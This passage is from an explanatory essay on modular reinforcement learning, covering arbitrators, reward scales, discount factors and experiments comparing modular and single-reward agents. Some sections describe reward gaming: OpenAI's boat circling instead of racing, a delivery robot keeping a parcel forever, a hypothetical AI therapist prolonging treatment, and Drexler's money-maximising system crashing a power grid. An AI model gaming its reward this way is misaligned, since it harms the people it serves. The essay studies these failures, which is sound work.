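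GM-Sarsa settled at a lower score with the scaled module than with the original. Arbi-Q reached about the same score in both cases, similar to GM-Sarsa's with the original modules. It did equally well when its modules used Q-learning instead of Sarsa.

The rewards themselves explain most of this result:

| What happens in the step | Arbitrator's reward | Sum of module rewards | Sum with Avoid Wolf × 10 |
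|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The rabbit eats | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| The wolf catches the rabbit | 0 | −1.1 | −10.1 |

Compared with an uneventful step, a meal raises the arbitrator's reward by 0.5 and a capture lowers it by 0.5. In the original summed reward, a meal adds 1.1 and a capture subtracts 1.1. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by the same positive number does not change the best policy. So these two columns specify the same goal, except on steps when the rabbit eats and meets the wolf at once. The third column specifies a different goal, in which a capture outweighs ten meals instead of offsetting one.

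GM-Sarsa had not necessarily learned badly with the scaled module, because the scaling gave it a more cautious goal but it was still scored on the original one. Arbi-Q trained directly on the score, which GM-Sarsa didn't have. Arbi-Q's resistance to scaling also follows from its design, because multiplying a module's rewards by 10 doesn't change which action that module ranks first. The experiment confirms that Arbi-Q works as intended on a small grid, but it isn't an even comparison of the two methods.

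### What the arbitrator's reward costs

Arbi-Q removes the need for comparable scales, but it requires a new reward for the whole agent. The modules' rewards determine which actions they propose, and the arbitrator's reward determines how to trade food against safety. Simpkins and Isbell call this requirement a "small cost", though they concede that it is not obvious how to write such a reward. They suggest thinking of it as the greater good that the modules serve, such as a longer life, or as the score in a video game. Using a score worked well for the rabbit, but OpenAI's boat shows that a game's score can be a poor guide to what the designer wants.

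If the arbitrator counts as a module, Arbi-Q violates non-dictatorship. Simpkins and Isbell add that, by Arrow's theorem, the other properties will still hold. This doesn't follow, because the theorem only rules out having all five properties, and a method that lacks one may lack others too. Arbi-Q does have scale invariance, and it has unanimity once it stops choosing at random. But the main reason the theorem doesn't apply to Arbi-Q is that its choices depend on a reward that came from none of the modules.

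Dividing the problem also saves much less if the arbitrator needs the full state. For the rabbit, the arbitrator needs a value for each of two modules in each of 15,625 states. That makes 31,250 values, half as many as a single learner needs, and the modules need another 5,000. With four modules and four actions, the arbitrator's table would be as large as the single learner's. A designer can avoid this by giving the arbitrator a simpler state, perhaps only the distance to the wolf, if that is enough to decide which module to use.

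A designer who has trained a good Avoid Wolf module can reuse it in another agent without changing its rewards, as long as the new world contains the features the module needs. The new agent's arbitrator still has to learn when to follow the module.

Like W-learning, Arbi-Q can't choose a compromise that no module ranks first. Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge this limitation and suggest methods that mix the two approaches.

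### Weighting modules instead of choosing one

Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed such a mixture, called GRACIAS. Its arbitrator looks at the state and gives each module a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. The agent takes the action with the largest weighted sum:

w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + …

The arbitrator then receives a reward for the whole agent and learns which weights increase it. If Avoid Wolf's rewards are ten times too large, weights of 1 for Find Food and 0.1 for Avoid Wolf restore the original sum, and the rabbit in the first example goes north again. Equal weights give the same result as the plain sum, and a weight of 1 for one module and 0 for the others gives the same result as Arbi-Q.

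The weights can also correct some mistakes in the modules' values. The modules in GRACIAS use Q-learning, which left an agent standing still between four pieces of fruit. An arbitrator that gave all the weight to one piece would get the agent moving. But weighting can't select some good compromises, because another option scores higher whatever the weights are.

The modules and the arbitrator are neural networks that learn at the same time, which could make learning unstable because the same weights lead to different actions as the modules' values change. Gupta and colleagues let the modules learn faster than the arbitrator, so that the modules' values appear almost fixed from the arbitrator's side. They prove that a simplified version with tables of Q-values converges, though possibly to a policy that is only locally optimal.

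The experiments compared three ways of combining modules in three environments: a version of the rabbit's world, a racetrack and the Atari game Qbert. Each method had five training runs. When the modules' scales did not match, the plain sum learned poor policies. The scales did not affect Arbi-Q, but it learned slowly and also ended up with poor policies. GRACIAS learned good policies in all three environments.

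The newer rabbit world is less favourable to Arbi-Q than Simpkins and Isbell's own experiment because the predator follows the rabbit almost all the time. When the arbitrator chooses the food module, the rabbit ignores the predator, and when it chooses the predator module, the rabbit doesn't collect food. The best policy uses both modules at once, letting the food module choose among only the safe actions. Gupta and colleagues also noticed that the graphs in the earlier paper had different horizontal scales, and that Arbi-Q had needed far more training than GM-Sarsa even in that experiment.

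The researchers deliberately chose mismatched rewards with which the plain sum did badly, so the comparison is harder on it than it needed to be. With well-matched rewards, the plain sum did about as well as GRACIAS in the rabbit's world and on the racetrack, and learned slightly faster at first because it had no weights to learn. In Qbert, the plain sum failed even after long training. Gupta and colleagues think this is because the importance of each module changes during the game, which no fixed scale can reflect.

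To match the rewards, they tried many combinations of scales and called a combination "comparable" if the plain sum did about as well as a single learner trained on the overall reward. The method therefore still relied on a reward for the whole agent, although only the researchers used it. A programmer who sets the scales by hand while watching how the agent behaves does something similar, but keeps the overall goal in their head.

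GRACIAS also protects less fully against mismatched reward scales than Arbi-Q, because its arbitrator has to learn to compensate for them. A module whose rewards are a thousand times too large needs a weight near 0.001, and a small error in that weight would have a large effect.

### Combining probabilities

Another way to avoid mismatched Q-values is to have modules output action probabilities. Wolf and Musolesi (2023), in *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning*, do this because some of their modules have no Q-values. One applies written rules, such as never moving forward into lava. Another searches a database of past episodes for similar situations. Others contain policies learned by an earlier agent. A selector either picks one module at each step or averages all the modules' probabilities with learned weights.

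Averaging needed less experience to learn than the methods it was compared with in all four test environments, while picking a single module made training noisier. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues' finding that giving one module full control is a disadvantage.

Probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, but they don't show how much is at stake. Suppose the lava rule gives moving forward a probability of 0, another module gives it 0.9, and the selector weights them at 0.3 and 0.7. The agent then steps into the lava with a probability of 0.63. The selector has to learn from the reward for the whole task to give the rule nearly all the weight when there is lava ahead. Wolf and Musolesi likewise say that Arbi-Q and GRACIAS can handle different scales because they use an overall reward.

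### Modules with different discount factors

Modules can also discount the future at different rates, which is why the agent at the bramble patch reversed its preference with distance. Pitis proves in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) that when objectives have different discount factors, no Markov reward can combine them consistently, even if each objective has a Markov reward of its own. The combined reward has to depend on history.

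Procrastination shows why. Suppose an agent chooses each morning between playing for the day and starting a job. A day of play is worth 1 to a play module with a discount factor of 0.5. Starting the job is worth 8 to a work module with a discount factor of 0.9, and it puts an end to play. On the first morning, the agent's plans have these values:

| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start work today | 0 | 8 | 8 |
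| Play today, start work tomorrow | 1 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| Play for two days, then start work | 1.5 | 6.48 | 7.98 |
| Play forever | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The best plan is to play for one day and then start work. But the agent faces the same choice the next morning, and if it adds up the values in the same way, it again finds that plan best. It then puts off the job every morning and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

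An arbitrator that adds up the values of Q-learning modules does this too. The play module values playing at 2 and the work module values it at 7.2, since Q-learning computes each value as if that module will choose every later action. The total of 9.2 is higher than the 8 for starting work, so the agent never starts. With Sarsa modules, neither always starting work nor always playing is stable. If the agent always starts work when it can, the modules learn values that total 8.2 for one day of play and 8 for starting work. If it always plays, the totals are 2 for playing and 8 for starting work.

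To follow its original plan, the agent has to keep discounting from the first morning. On the second morning, it therefore multiplies the play module's values by 0.5 and the work module's by 0.9. Another day of play followed by work is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.98, while starting work right away is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the agent starts work.

A single reward with a discount factor of 0.9 can produce the same behaviour if a day of play is worth 1 on the first day, 0.56 on the second and 0.31 on the third. This reward is not Markov, because two identical days of play earn different amounts. It becomes Markov again if the agent's state includes one number per module, recording how far that module's weight has fallen.

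Following the agent's original plan may not be desirable, because under that plan the module with the lower discount factor loses almost all its influence over time. This is harmless if the module represents a taste for play, but not if it represents the need to avoid predators, which remains just as important. A designer may prefer to give both modules the same discount factor, or to tolerate some inconsistency.

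Arbi-Q and GRACIAS avoid the conflict by giving the arbitrator one discount factor for the overall reward. A module's discount factor then affects only its proposals or Q-values. Even if the play module favors playing every day, the arbitrator can still learn to follow the work module on the first morning. The designer has to choose the arbitrator's discount factor as well as its reward, and both apply to the agent as a whole.

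## Modular and single-reward agents compared in experiments

Unlike a single-reward agent, a modular agent needs either an arbitrator or modules with matching scales. Several teams have tested whether this extra work is worthwhile by running both kinds of agent on the same task. The modular agents usually performed better, but they often differed from the single-reward agents in several ways at once, including their rewards, their networks and how much task information their designers had given them.

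### Four needs on one grid

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, controlled for some of these differences. Their simulated agent has four internal levels, which start at 0.5 and have a set-point of 5. Each level falls by 0.004 per step and rises when the agent stands near the matching resource. The four resources lie at the corners of a square and never run out. The agent starts in the centre and sees only the 3 by 3 block of cells around it, so it has to search for the resources.

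The single-reward agent is one neural network that learns Q-values from the fall in overall drive, using Keramati and Gutkin's formula. The modular agent has four smaller networks, one per need. It adds their Q-values for each action and takes the action with the largest sum. Each agent has about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total. Each of the four networks receives all four resources and levels, so the modular agent doesn't benefit from a smaller state. Both agents use a discount factor of 0.5, which the researchers chose because it suited the single-reward agent best.

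Both agents began by moving at random and gradually reduced the share of random moves to 1 per cent. The researchers varied the length of this exploration period from 1 step to 10,000 and measured how far the levels were from their set-points in the second half of each 30,000-step run. The single-reward agent did better with longer exploration. The modular agent did equally well at every length, and with only one step of exploration it matched or beat the best single-reward agents.

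Dulberg and colleagues hypothesize that when the agent pursues one need, it also explores in ways that help it learn to meet the others. When the food module leads the agent to food, the water module receives experience from cells it would not have chosen to visit. Because it uses Q-learning, it can learn from those steps even though another module chose them. Once the agent has eaten, another module takes over and leads it elsewhere. This explanation is plausible, but a single-reward agent also has four needs that should draw it to different places, and the experiment doesn't test the explanation separately.

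The modular agent also learned faster. In runs with 5,000 steps of initial exploration, it held its levels steady sooner than the single-reward agent, which overshot the set-points. Halfway through these runs, the researchers fixed one level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered before. The modular agent kept the other three levels near their set-points, but the single-reward agent lost control of them and showed no clear recovery.

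### The effect of the reward formula

The modular and single agents learned from different total rewards. With the exponents that Dulberg and colleagues used, each module's drive is the square of its own deviation, while the single agent's drive is the square root of the sum of all the deviations' fourth powers. The table shows the reward for bringing one level from a deviation of 1 to its set-point.

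| Deviations of the other three levels | Single-reward agent | Module for that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 15, 1, 1 | 0.002 | 1 |

The last row corresponds to the test in which the level was fixed at 20, which is 15 above the set-point. Fixing the level there makes the single agent's reward for meeting this need more than 100 times smaller than in the second row, while the module's reward stays the same. The single agent may therefore have failed because its reward was almost zero, and a single network with a different reward might have succeeded.

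Training a single network on the sum of the modules' rewards could separate the two explanations, but the 2022 paper reports no such test. The results on exploration and learning speed have the same weakness, though the rewards differ less when all the levels are close to their set-points.

The team's follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), compared modular and single-reward agents in a variety of simulated environments. Modular agents again explored without being made to, coped better when the environment changed, and continued to meet their needs as the number of needs grew. Their analysis suggested that the last two advantages came from the exploration and from more efficient representations. Results from a variety of environments make it less likely that the first findings were specific to one grid.

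### Separating the reward from the network

An earlier experiment, in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), comes closer to the missing test. Five pieces of fruit, each worth 1, lay on a 10 by 10 grid, in locations chosen each time from ten possibilities. The single-reward and modular agents used the same network, which calculates a set of Q-values for each location and adds the sets together. In the single-reward agent, only the total had to predict the reward, whereas in the modular agent each set had to predict the reward from its own location.

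The modular agent learned clearly better than the single-reward agent. Different goals can't explain this, because the ten rewards added up exactly to the original one, and neither can better exploration, because a random policy generated the training data for both. The remaining explanation is that the modular network gets more detailed feedback. When the agent eats a piece of fruit, this feedback shows which location the reward came from, while the single-reward network has to infer it from many episodes.

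The researchers then removed the irrelevant inputs from each set of Q-values, leaving only the agent's position and whether there was fruit at that location. This helped the modular version but made the single-reward version worse.

The modular version did best when each module valued actions as if all later moves would be random, whereas the single-reward version did best with ordinary Q-learning. The modular version was not guaranteed to learn an optimal policy, but van Seijen and colleagues accept this because they want values that are easy to learn and lead to a good policy.

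In *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, Staples (2026) tested the opposite combination, a modular network with one reward. The simulated agent has to reach food while avoiding obstacles and a moving predator. Four controllers (stabilise, avoid, approach and explore) each output a movement, and a learned arbiter combines them. All the parts learn from a single reward that covers food, collisions and the predator. Staples compared the modular network with two ordinary networks of similar size, one with memory and one without.

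| Controller | Parameters | Average return over six runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, with memory | 476,063 | −2,799 | 964 |
| Single network, with memory | 464,133 | −3,778 | 628 |
| Single network, without memory | 438,021 | −4,728 | 772 |

The modular controller had the best average, so modular wiring may help even without separate rewards, but the evidence is weak. With six runs each, the gap between the two controllers with memory is only about two standard errors, and the modular controller's results varied more. The network without memory trained too unstably to be a good comparison. None of the controllers mastered the task. The agent loses at least 26 points for each step close to the predator, so a return of −2,799 corresponds to about 100 such steps in an episode of at most 256.

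*Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* provides further evidence that modular networks help. Agents navigating with incomplete information learned better and adapted better to new tasks when their networks had more specialised parts. An agent with a separate network and a separate reward for each need may therefore benefit from both the separate networks and the separate rewards, and the experiments by Dulberg and colleagues can't show how much each contributes.

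### Ms. Pac-Man and the knowledge behind the score

Van Seijen and colleagues also applied their method to Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own reward function and added up the resulting values. The table shows scores from the usual starting position and from random points in games that people had played. A3C is a standard single-reward method.

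| Player | Usual start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Modular agent | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier result by a program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C, given object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| A3C, given the screen | 2,168 | 626 |

The modular agent trained on about 150 million frames and A3C on 800 million. The researchers gave one version of A3C the object positions that the modular agent used, but its score hardly changed, so the modular agent's advantage did not come from those positions alone.

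But the modular agent had much more help than that. Its designers told it that points come from objects and that an object's value depends on how easily Ms. Pac-Man can reach its location. The agent therefore learned how to reach each location on each of the game's four maps, which required close to 1,800 separate value functions. It valued a pellet by multiplying the value for reaching its location by 10, the number of points a pellet is worth. When the pellet was gone, its value was zero, so the agent did not have to learn what eating it would change. The designers also added a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost, which in the game itself leads only to the loss of a life.

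This experiment shows convincingly what a good decomposition can do, but it is not a controlled comparison of modular and single rewards. A single-reward agent with the same knowledge might also have beaten A3C, and the single-reward programs in the table date from 2016 or earlier. In another experiment, the modular agent reached the maximum score of 999,990 by recording successful sequences of moves and replaying them, which works only because the game always starts the same way.

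The researchers revised their method for coordinating the modules several times. The first version added up the modules' values and kept repeating the same bad route, which they compare to a robot continually hitting a wall. They fixed this by adding random values to the actions for the first 50 steps of each game. The next version reached about 10,000 points, but its scores fell as it learned more about ghosts. When few pellets were left, the agent put avoiding ghosts ahead of eating pellets and had trouble finishing levels.

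The weights explain why. Suppose one pellet remains, and its unweighted value is 0.1 higher for going left than for going right. Multiplying by 10 gives left an advantage of 1. A ghost's value is multiplied by −1,000, so a difference of only 0.001 in that value can cancel the advantage. The researchers solved the problem by rescaling the combined value of everything that earns points to a range of 0 to 1 and changing the ghost weight from −1,000 to −10.

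The need for random values also limits the claim that modular agents explore by themselves. All the versions with added exploration passed 10,000 points in training, but the version without it did very poorly. One likely reason Dulberg and colleagues' agent differed is that its needs changed as it met them, so control kept passing to other modules. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a few pellets doesn't reduce the agent's drive to eat more.

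### Six ways to run a house robot

Adding up Q-values is only one way to combine modules. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, described eight methods and tested six in a simulated house, where a robot has to vacuum dirt, put out fires, follow strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to its plug. An overall reward gives, for example, 1 point for picking up dirt and 5 for putting out a fire.

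One of the six methods is a single Q-learner trained on the overall reward. Lin's design uses five modules and a switch that learns from the overall reward which module's action to take. The other four methods use eight modules with W-learning or a variant of it. In the simplest variant, the agent takes the action with the largest Q-value in any module. In the "negotiated" variant, the modules compare their possible losses directly at every step instead of learning them from experience.

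| Method | Points per 100 steps | Values a full table would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Single Q-learner | 6.3 | 10,800,000 |
| Strict priorities, written by hand | 8.6 | – |
| W-learning, each module sees part of the state | 13.4 | 1,600 |
| Learned switch | 13.6 | 9,601,440 |
| W-learning, weights based on the full state | 14.9 | 9,601,440 |
| Largest Q-value wins | 15.3 | 1,440 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.2 | 1,440 |

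Every modular method scored at least twice as much as the single learner. But the single learner was a weak baseline, since even the handwritten program beat it. A table for the single learner would have been too large for Humphrys's computer, so it used small neural networks and never came close to the best policy. The modules could use exact tables because Humphrys had chosen the few facts each one needed.

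The four W-learning methods also had the advantage of tuned rewards. Humphrys used a genetic algorithm to search for the best reward sizes for the eight modules, testing each combination on the overall score. The 18.2 is therefore the best result from a long search for a high score on the same test. He also adjusted the single learner's networks and training, but kept its reward fixed. The learned switch scored 13.6 without a reward search, since all its modules had rewards of 1 and 0. Comparing it with the single learner is therefore the fairest comparison in the table, and suggests that much of the gain came from dividing the task rather than tuning the rewards.

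Humphrys concludes that selfish modules do better than ones guided by an overall reward. He did not test the two methods that consider all the modules' interests together, one of which is the plain sum that Dulberg and colleagues and van Seijen and colleagues later used successfully. He expected those methods to dither and to ignore a single module in an emergency, but his experiment provides no evidence of either.

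### What happens when priorities change

The plain sum can also make bad choices, as Mahajan and Seymour (2025) show in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*. Their example concerns Dulberg and colleagues' method. An agent values two juices equally and chooses between a left and a right path, each of which leads to a second choice. They give only the resulting values, but amounts like these would produce them:

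| Path | Options at the end | Average of the modules' values | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 7 of juice 1, or 3 of juice 2 | (7 + 3) / 2 = 5 | 7 / 2 = 3.5 |
| Right | 1 of juice 1, or 9 of juice 2 | (1 + 9) / 2 = 5 | 9 / 2 = 4.5 |

The illusion of control makes the paths appear equally good to the agent, so it chooses between them at random and gets less juice on average than if it always went right.

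Modules that learn by Sarsa avoid this mistake but have trouble when priorities change. While the agent is pursuing juice 2, the module for juice 1 learns how much juice 1 the agent gets along the way, which may be very little. When juice 1 becomes important again, that module's values are out of date. Q-learning modules don't have this problem, because their values don't depend on what the agent is pursuing.

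Mahajan and Seymour proposed *soft Q-learning* to avoid both problems. Each module replaces the value of the best next action with a smoothed average that gives more weight to better actions, and the agent incurs a penalty for departing from a default policy. They tested it in a grid of four rooms with three goals, where the goal that mattered changed every 1,000 episodes. Soft Q-learning earned more reward than the other methods they compared, including Sarsa modules and a method that predicts which states the agent will visit under its current policy. After a switch back to an earlier goal, the predictive method took orders of magnitude more steps than soft Q-learning.

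Modules have an advantage even if they don't learn faster. An agent with a separate value for each goal can act on new weights at once, while an agent that has learned only a combined value has to relearn it. But soft Q-learning is guaranteed to combine values optimally only if the rewards are also combined by a soft maximum, which is a different goal from maximising their weighted sum. In simulations, an additive version of soft Q-learning did better than adding up ordinary Q-values.

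### Larger and less tidy tasks

Dulberg and colleagues predict that modular agents will have a greater advantage over single learners in more complex environments and with more needs, because a single learner then has more combinations to learn about. They planned to test this in detailed 3D worlds. The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 test other kinds of task, and each leaves something unexplained or untested.

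*Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) describes robots that learn to handle collisions with one another. The researchers first used a reward that aligned each robot's goal with the swarm's, then replaced it with a selfish one. The modular learner did as well as before, but the learner they compared it with did much worse. The researchers say they have no explanation for this, so it is hard to predict whether it would happen elsewhere.

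Some industrial tasks are easier to divide because each module can control its own equipment. In *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025), a benchmark based on a sorting and pressing plant, one agent chooses between two sorting modes and another decides when to press material into bales. A single agent for the whole plant has to choose among 22 combinations. The modular version doesn't have to select one shared action, the step that caused most of the problems in Ms. Pac-Man. The comparison changes the reward as well as the design, because the sorting agent is rewarded for purity and the pressing agent for throughput and efficiency, while the single agent receives one unified reward.

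The small worlds also favour modules in a way that a larger world might not. Dulberg and colleagues assumed that each resource affects only one need, and in the fruit task a piece of fruit is worth 1 whatever else the agent has eaten. But a real animal becomes thirsty after eating salty food. If a modular agent did too, its food module would receive the full reward for the meal, and its water module would have to learn that eating causes thirst. The water module could not learn this if the designer had removed food from its inputs as irrelevant.

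## Whether module rewards are easier to specify correctly

Most experiments on modular agents start with the rewards already chosen. To choose them, a designer has to decide which modules the agent has, what each one earns reward for, and how much each one counts. Someone who writes a single reward covering food, water and predators faces much the same decisions, because they also have to list these concerns, define them and weigh them against each other. Modules make rewards easier to specify only if they simplify one of these decisions without complicating another just as much.

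### The case for narrow rewards

A narrow task often has an outcome that anyone can check. The designer of the Find Food module can tell at every step whether the rabbit has eaten, and can write a reward for that without considering wolves. It is much harder to score whether the rabbit is living well.

Narrow modules also make faults easier to find. The designer can run Find Food alone in a world without a wolf. If the rabbit then starves next to its food, something is wrong with that module's reward, inputs or learning. The complete agent might behave the same way only because a wolf was nearby.

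A designer using a single reward can do part of this by writing the reward as a sum of terms and recording each term separately. The designer can then see how much the agent earned from each term, but not which term it was pursuing when it went east, because the agent learned only one value for going east. In a modular agent, each module learns its own value, so the designer can see that Find Food gave east 0.8 and Avoid Wolf gave it −0.4.

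Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, applies the argument for narrow goals to whole AI systems. He proposes that advanced AI could consist of many systems that each perform limited tasks, such as translating a book or designing a machine part. These *comprehensive AI services*, as he calls them, would include developing new services. He argues that a single agent for everything would be harder to align with human wishes because "the goals of a single agent must motivate all (and only) useful tasks".

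Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky's example of an agent whose goal is to play the best possible game of chess, which gives it a reason to turn every available resource into chess-playing machinery. A translation program has no such reason, however capable, because its task ends once it has translated the sentence. Drexler thinks practically all useful tasks are, or can be, limited in scope and duration. He includes the tasks that coordinate the system, such as asking users what they want, choosing a service and checking its quality.

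But a limited task can still have the wrong reward. OpenAI's boat only had to finish a race, and anyone could see whether it had, but it circled in a lagoon instead. The narrow task made the mistake harmless but no less likely. Drexler's argument therefore better supports the view that narrow rewards limit the damage from errors than the view that they prevent errors.

Drexler's services also operate under easier conditions than the rabbit's modules. People choose the services' tasks and can inspect the results, whereas the modules compete over every step of one body without human guidance. Drexler warns that linked services might start to behave like an agent that nobody intended to build. He also describes a reinforcement learning system with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system might profit by betting against a company and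 then crashing a power grid. One component with an open-ended reward is enough to remove the protection that the others' limits provide.

### One environment at a time

Experimental evidence indicates that dividing up reward design helps, although the division was by environment, not by module. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) addresses a common problem in which adjusting a robot's reward to correct its behaviour in one room spoils its behaviour in another. In the paper's method, the designer writes a separate reward for each room, and a program infers a single shared reward from them.

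The program treats each written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that the designer probably chose a reward that produces good behaviour in that particular environment:

P(written reward | true reward, environment) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the resulting behaviour)

The number β sets how reliable the designer is assumed to be. The program multiplies these probabilities across the environments to calculate how plausible each candidate for the true reward is. The robot then plans with the average of the candidates, weighted by plausibility.

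Suppose a robot loses 1 point of reward for each step. In one room, it can avoid a fragile vase by walking 3 extra steps, and the designer wants it to. Any penalty above 3 for passing close to the vase works there, so the designer might write 400. In another room, the detour takes 10 extra steps, and the designer would rather the robot went past the vase. A penalty of 0 works there. Neither penalty works in both rooms, nor does their average of 200. But the program works from the two routes, which together imply a penalty between about 3 and 10.

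In the first study, 30 people used sliders to set weights for different types of terrain in five grid worlds, once for each grid separately and once for all five together. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm, which had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. The researchers then measured how much reward a robot would lose in new environments if it used the resulting weights. Averaged over both studies, separate design took 51.4 per cent less time than joint design and lost 69.8 per cent less reward. It still lost less when the researchers applied their inference method to the jointly designed rewards too, so the inference alone does not explain the difference.

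In further experiments, the advantage of separate rewards depended on how many of the five terrains each grid contained. People did better with separate rewards when grids contained three or four terrains. With two, the trade-offs were trivial. With all five, people had to weigh every terrain at once whichever method they used, and the two methods performed about equally well. The saving in time was clear with five grids but not with three, seven or nine.

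Ratner and colleagues showed participants the desired route, gave them the list of features, and asked for weights that would reproduce the route. The studies therefore measure how hard it is to turn a known behaviour into weights, but not how hard it is to decide what the robot should do or to notice that a feature is missing.

The result supports dividing the design work, which does not require dividing the agent into modules. Each participant still had to trade off every concern present in a grid, whereas a module's reward covers only one concern. The method also produces one reward for the whole robot. The designer of a modular agent might use the method to infer the relative scales of the modules' rewards, by showing the right behaviour in a few situations where two modules disagree, but the studies did not test this.

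### Concerns that no module covers

Suppose a household robot has modules for dirt, fires and its battery. A broken vase changes none of their rewards, so the robot will knock a vase over if that gets it to the dirt one step sooner.

A single reward that leaves out vases has the same gap. Ratner and colleagues mention a self-driving car whose designer wrote the reward with clear weather in mind and never specified that the car should slow down on a wet road. But a single reward doesn't have to be a list of things specified in advance. The robot's owner could give it a mark out of ten every evening, and a broken vase would lower the mark even if nobody had thought about vases beforehand. Such a mark is hard to learn from, though, because it arrives only once a day and doesn't show which actions affected it.

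A designer has to identify a concern before building a module for it. A modular agent would need an arbitrator that learns from the evening mark to benefit from that mark, and the designer would then be relying on a reward for the whole agent again.

A modular agent is easier to repair, however. After the first broken vase, an engineer can write an Avoid Vases module, train it separately and add it to the agent. If the dirt module uses Q-learning, it needs no retraining, whereas a single learner would have to relearn its values. Easier repair helps a lot if the first accident is minor, but very little if it is a disaster.

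Other harms arise only from a combination of modules. A tidying module might put the knives in a low drawer, while a play module teaches a toddler to open drawers. Both modules earn full reward. The designer could add a third module to prevent this danger, but it would need information about both knives and toddlers, and each such addition loses some of the benefit of keeping module states small.

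### Paying for the means

Outcomes that are narrow and easy to check are often means to something else, so a designer who looks for them will tend to reward means. Eating, for example, is good for a rabbit because it keeps the rabbit alive, and picking up dirt is useful because someone wants a clean floor. Marklund and colleagues show that even a small reward for a means can turn out very badly.

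Their example has three states and can be illustrated with a delivery robot. The robot waits at a depot, where a parcel arrives every 100 steps on average. Carrying a parcel gives a reward of −1 per step. At each step with a parcel, the robot can keep it or deliver it. Delivering it earns a reward of 100 and returns the robot to the depot. A robot that delivers every parcel spends on average 100 steps waiting, one carrying and one delivering. It earns 99 in 102 steps, or 0.97 per step.

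To encourage the robot to pick up parcels, the designer gives it a reward of 5 for each step it spends carrying one, compared with 100 for a delivery.

| What the robot does | Intended reward per step | Written reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers every parcel | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Keeps the first parcel forever | −1 | 5 |

Under the written reward, the optimal policy is to keep the first parcel, which is the worst possible policy under the intended reward. Any written reward above 0.99 for carrying has the same effect, so the designer would have to lower the bonus a lot for the change to help.

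Marklund and colleagues describe such errors as a mixture of a state's true reward and its *value*, the reward that the state leads to later. They prove that, however small the share of value, the worst policy becomes optimal if deliveries are valuable enough and the wait for the next parcel is long enough. With the numbers above, a share of just over 2 per cent is enough.

Rewards learned from people can contain a much larger share. In a common method, people choose between two short clips of behaviour, and a program looks for a reward that explains their choices by what happens within the clips. But people also think about what will happen next, so they prefer a clip that ends with a parcel in the robot's hands to one that ends at an empty depot. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps in this way, the learned reward equals the value, apart from a constant.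 For the delivery robot, carrying a parcel would score 97 points more than waiting, and delivering it 99 more. The robot would again keep the parcel, although carrying it really loses 1 point.

An environment is dangerous in this respect when the agent cannot return often to the high-reward state but can easily remain in a low-reward state that leads there. The video game Montezuma's Revenge is one example. In one experiment, an agent with a learned reward had to climb a ladder to reach a key, and completing the level would have ended the game. The agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that has learned to value getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute. A cured patient needs no more sessions, so the therapist could collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise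 indefinitely. A responsible company would notice and correct this, but might then find the therapist pursuing some other intermediate step.

The proofs that the worst policy becomes optimal cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the realistic cases fit their definition of the error loosely. The example still applies to modules. Suppose the robot has a Carry module that earns 5 per step and a Deliver module that earns 100 per delivery. If the arbitrator adds up their Q-values and both modules learn from the robot's actual choices, the modules act as one agent with the written reward in the table, so the robot keeps the parcel, just as it would if the reward had not been split.

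With a single reward, the usual fix is to give the robot 5 when it picks up a parcel and subtract 5 when it lets go, so that holding on earns nothing more. This form of shaping preserves the policy that was best under the original reward, but a Carry module has no original reward, only the bonus. An arbitrator that learns from the number of deliveries could solve the problem by ignoring Carry once the robot has a parcel, because it is rewarded for the final goal.

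Defenders of modules can reply that the designer should have rewarded deliveries. Find Food, for example, earns its positive reward for eating, not for getting closer to food. Modules may also make designers less tempted to reward means. A learner with 625 states needs far fewer meals than one with 15,625 to pass the value of a meal back to every state, so it has less need of bonuses along the way. Rewarding the end works when somebody can identify it and the agent reaches it reasonably often. For a module meant to serve a distant goal, such as the owner's health, the designer has little choice but to reward a means.

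### Modules that work against each other

Sometimes two parts of an agent seem to need opposite rewards. A young songbird has to learn which movements produce a good song, so better singing should earn more reward. It also has to decide how long to practise before looking for food, and practice should be more rewarding the worse it sings. With a single reward for good singing, the worst singers would have the least reason to practise. Separate rewards for the two decisions remove this conflict. A single reward for improvement might too, if it penalised getting worse, so separate rewards are convenient here but not proven necessary.

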